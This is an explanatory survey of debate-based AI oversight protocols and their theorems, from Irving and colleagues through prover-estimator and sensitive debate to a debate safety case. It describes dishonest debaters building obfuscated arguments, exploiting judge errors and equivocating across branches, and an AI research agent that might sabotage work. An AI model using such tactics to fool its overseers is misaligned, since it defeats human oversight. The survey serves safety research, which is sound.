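Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm in their formal analysis. A proponent defends a claim and a challenger disputes it. They take turns making statements, with limits on the length and number of statements. Because the game is finite and both debaters see every statement, it has a value in pure strategies, as chess does.

Their main theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For every such problem, there is a fast judge with which the proponent can win the game exactly when its claim is true.

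Suppose the proponent states how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the challenger picks a half whose count is wrong. After 1,000 halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

A proponent with the right count cannot lose this game. A challenger can always beat a wrong count but has to know which half count is wrong, and finding out would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite. The proponent can make up a wrong count without doing this computation. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

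Irving and colleagues also tested a small game in which the order of play mattered. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels to a judge, a network that saw only those pixels. The honest debater had to argue for the correct digit and the liar for a wrong one. The honest debater won 81.5% of the time when the liar moved first and 67.4% when the honest debater did. If the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, these figures rose to 90.4% and 87.4%. Without that commitment, the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels best supported.

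Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could make their statements simultaneously to remove the advantage of moving second. The game would still be finite, so it would have a value, but the debaters might need to randomise to guarantee it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

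Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number. If the debate continues by halving the range, a challenger that guesses which half to pursue each time has less than one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of ending at a factor.

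The honest debater can offer a proof that the test is reliable, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains a mistake that it cannot locate. The judge sees only correct steps when it checks the honest proof, and almost only correct steps when it checks the dishonest proof.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the judge might learn that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof. They were more worried by questions in physics, where they found no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. A debater can build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater soon has many plausible false assumptions to argue from. Honest arguments were also long, and the judge often had to be at least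 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side.

If each debater must be one of finitely many programs, von Neumann's theorem still applies, so the game has a value even when a debater can obfuscate. But that value may favour the liar, because none of the permitted programs can find the flaw in the obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters could find its flaws by checking steps at random. An argument could meet this condition by being short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

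### Honest strategies that beat every opponent

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters write the argument out in full. In the simplest version, there is an agreed step-by-step procedure for answering the question, and some steps require human judgment. The proponent writes down the result of every step, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

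Any challenge fails if every step of the procedure is right. If the answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and a challenger can find it by carrying out the procedure itself. The debaters need only slightly more time than the procedure takes, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the procedure's length.

The opponent may be any program, with no limit on its running time, so the strategy sets are infinite and von Neumann's theorem does not apply. The result holds without the theorem. When the claim is true, one honest proponent beats every challenger, so the lower value of the proponent's chance of winning is 1. When the claim is false, one honest challenger beats every proponent, so the upper value is 0.

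A second version allows for human judgments that vary. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to decide whether a particular study has a clear flaw. The proponent states the probability that a human rater would find one, say 3/4. The debaters use this probability to draw the result of the step. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. That fraction is uniformly random if either number is, so neither debater can bias the draw alone. If the challenger objects to the claimed probability, human raters assess the study and the judge compares their answers with the proponent's claim.

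In this version, an honest proponent wins with probability at least 3/5 when the claim is true, and an honest challenger limits the proponent's chance of winning to at most 2/5 when it is false. The lower value is therefore at least 3/5 for true claims and the upper value at most 2/5 for false ones, so the judge can tell the two cases apart whether or not the game has a value. A majority vote over 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time.

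The fixed number of human judgments can still be large. Even if an error in the ratings changes the final probability by at most its own size, the constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

The more serious limitation is that the proponent must write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when there is a short version that only another AI could check. The debaters then have to explore a small part of the long argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

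### When the challenger's strategy depends on the prover

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The protocol dates from 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

A prover answers a question and divides its argument into q subclaims. An estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. After d rounds, a human judges whether the last subclaim is true. The prover's reward grows with the size of the estimator's errors, but only if the prover names their direction correctly.

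Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. A flaw that the prover cannot locate therefore gives it very little advantage.

The protocol has to reject correct arguments that are too fragile, because the estimator can defeat them by assigning every subclaim a small chance of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. The corrected error was in this definition, which originally used conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability.

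The guarantees for the two players differ in form. If the prover can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim, one honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against every estimator, however powerful. This is a uniform guarantee. In the other direction, for every prover there is some estimator that holds its average reward to

(the prover's chance of answering correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

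where η is a small error. This is only a case-by-case guarantee. To construct the estimator, Brown-Cohen and colleagues run the prover against itself and adjust the probabilities until the prover cannot distinguish them from the truth. A different prover might be able to.

Both strategy sets are finite, so the game has a value in mixed strategies. But going from a separate estimator for each prover to one estimator that works against every prover also requires a guarantee against random mixtures of provers, and the theorem covers only one prover at a time. Even with that guarantee, the result might be a random mixture of estimators, whereas training normally keeps a single network.

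Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first. Against the estimator's best reply, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. If η is small enough, a prover that maximises its payoff has to be right on almost every question.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has three rounds, so that ρᵈ⁺¹ is 256. The theorem then ensures that the prover is right more than 95% of the time only if the prover lacks a stable argument on at most one question in 25,600, and at most one question in 25,600 has subclaims it cannot answer. Each player must also be within 1/25,600 of its best payoff.

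The estimator can also need much more computation than the prover, because it must represent a probability for every combination of answers. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, which is 1,536 for three subclaims, about 1.2 billion for nine, and more than 10⁹¹ for 99.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded. This check is reliable only if the estimator plays close to its best reply, since a dishonest prover could also earn a high reward against a weak estimator.

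### Making honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments without requiring a reply tailored to the opponent. The proponent divides its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. Otherwise, it picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human judge can check it directly.

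In their example, the proponent claims that most papers on a topic support some conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proponent says that 66 of them support it. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proponent is lying about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that checks one of the 66 at random finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. Li and colleagues give a general lower bound of 1/4 for cases where the proponent cites two thirds of the papers. If the majority claim is false, the proponent must be lying about at least a sixth of all papers, and (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

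If the proponent instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single lie could reverse the majority, and a random check might find that lie only one time in 50. The challenger can then object that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from computer science called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability measure ρ. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets 1 and ρ is 50. If the challenger picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, it finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

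When a selected paper's claim is itself complicated, the proponent has to divide it again, and the challenger may miss the lie in any round. The chance of reaching a lie in d rounds is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ. In the table, ρ is 4 and every round has 99 subclaims.

| Rounds | Chance that one debate finds a lie | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Final claims in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
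| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 | about 9.5 billion |

The number of debates needed rises quickly with depth, but running them takes far less work than checking everything. The number also depends heavily on ρ. At a ρ of 50, three rounds would require about 374,000 debates.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for the proponent in the strict sense of the term. A proponent that can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim correctly always wins, so no other strategy could do better. The term is slightly loose for the challenger. In a single debate, a challenger that knew which paper the proponent was lying about would do better to check that paper than to pick one at random. After enough repetitions, random checks almost always beat a false claim, so no other strategy can do much better.

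These guarantees are uniform on both sides and hold for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's reward only on average over many questions.

The protocol rejects the RSA-2048 argument. The debater's conclusion requires every part of the range to be free of factors, so one error reverses it. If the debater divides the range into 1,000 parts, ρ is 1,000. But a correct proof with 1,000 essential steps, presented as 1,000 subclaims, also has a ρ of 1,000, so an honest proponent has to find a more robust argument or give up the claim.

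Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. If every division of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each final claim requires asking the judge a different question, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ human judgments. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, that is 58 judgments.

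### Whether the prover or the verifier commits first

Debate protocols fix the judge's rule in advance, but in a prover-verifier game the judge is a network, called the verifier, that learns along with a single prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering yes-or-no questions correctly and the prover for getting it to answer yes. These rewards agree when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no. The game is not zero-sum, so a minimax theorem cannot be used to show that the order of play is irrelevant.

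The simplest case shows why the order of play matters. The prover sees a bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sends the verifier either the bit's true value or a blank. The prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the verifier assigns to the bit being 1. Suppose the verifier always keeps p between 1% and 99%.

If the prover commits first to sending "1" whenever it can, and a blank otherwise, the verifier learns to answer 99% after a "1" and 1% after a blank, and the prover's average loss is about 2.31. If the prover commits to always sending a blank, the verifier can only answer 50%, and the loss is 0.69, so a prover that moves first does best by revealing nothing.

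If the verifier commits first to believing only a "1", the prover's best reply is to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier answers correctly whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the two choose simultaneously, this honest arrangement is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover always sends a blank and the verifier always answers 50%, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

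Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play, which also differ in when the players learn the question. Only two of these orders guarantee that an equilibrium amounts to an honest proof system. In both, the verifier chooses its strategy before it knows either the question or the prover's strategy. If the verifier knows the question first, it can choose the right answer without learning to check anything.

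Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images that contained a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of each image, and the prover learned to send the sign's location. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further, which tests whether the verifier's rule still works when the prover moves second. The retrained prover could not fool the verifier, and messages optimised directly against it fooled it about 1% of the time. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover failed against every false claim.

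In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits first and still benefits from honesty, because the rules that reward honesty are already in place. Those rules serve the same purpose as the verifier's strategy when the verifier commits first.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the verifier-first order to language models. It aims for a verifier that no prover from the same model family can fool, so its guarantee would not extend to stronger provers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a separate, fixed model choose the answer. The prover only translates that model's solution into a form the verifier can check.

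### The premises of a debate safety case

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It compares debate with an exhaustive process in which a judge would assess every branch of argument and counterargument. That process is impractical to run, and debate is meant to give nearly the same answers.

| Premise | What it concerns | Proposed support |
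|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an approximate equilibrium | Equilibrium | A proof for the chosen protocol |
| At that equilibrium, answers match the exhaustive process up to small errors | Equilibrium | A proof that covers obfuscated arguments |
| Small errors do not change the answers of the exhaustive process | Equilibrium | None yet |
| Training reaches such an equilibrium | Training | Diminishing returns, but no robust test for exploration hacking |
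| Further training during use keeps the error rate low | Training | Evidence that retraining is frequent and correctly set up |
| Step-by-step arguments can identify the truth | Judge | Theoretical arguments |
| Human judgments have little systematic error | Judge | Trial debates |
| A model that stands in for human judges imitates them accurately | Judge | Tests of whether it is capable of deception |

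Theorems proved in 2026 mostly strengthen the equilibrium premises. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate before it was published, and its first version contained an error, so a safety case should not treat a new proof as settled. Li and colleagues' protocol could now provide a simpler proof for stable arguments. Both protocols reject unstable arguments, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. Nobody yet knows how many arguments in AI research are stable enough for these protocols.

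*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial result on the training premises. It studies no-regret learning when a debater has too many possible statements to list. Even with a device that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, a fast learner's regret can grow with the square root of the number of statements, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ for statements of 1,000 bits. If the device adds suitable random noise to the scores before it picks a reply, the regret grows only with the logarithm of that number. For 1,000-bit statements, the average regret then falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. A trained language model is at best a rough substitute for such a device.

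Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy, because the best strategy does not depend on the opponent. But a challenger that faces an honest proponent loses whatever it does, so its reward does not encourage it to keep making random checks, and the cycle remains possible.

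Buhl and colleagues suggest a freezing test like the one for red teaming, in which the prover stays fixed while the estimator trains further. The test checks only one side of the equilibrium, because a different prover might still earn a higher reward.

The theorems use human judgment as the standard of truth and do not cover the premises about the judge. According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments have shown that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack. The benefit has not carried over to settings where the debaters have little or no extra information.

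Even rare errors by the judge can matter when a protocol repeats many debates. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct final claims, an honest proponent in the three-round case with 191 debates would lose at least one debate 85% of the time. The protocol could allow a few losses, but a proponent with a false claim might lose as few as 1.6% of its debates, which is hard to distinguish from the honest proponent's 1%.

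Systematic errors are worse, because training rewards the debaters for exploiting them. A false argument could also use one word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. A debater can expose such inconsistencies through cross-examination, by questioning separate copies of its opponent, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

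Even if all these premises hold, they only limit how often the agent is wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore add a premise about deployment, that the agent cannot do unacceptable harm with its remaining errors. They assume the worst about each error and propose resetting the agent's data centre regularly so that errors cannot build up. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and is wrong in 5% of them, the developer must show that a hostile system could not sabotage the research with 50 actions of its own choice.
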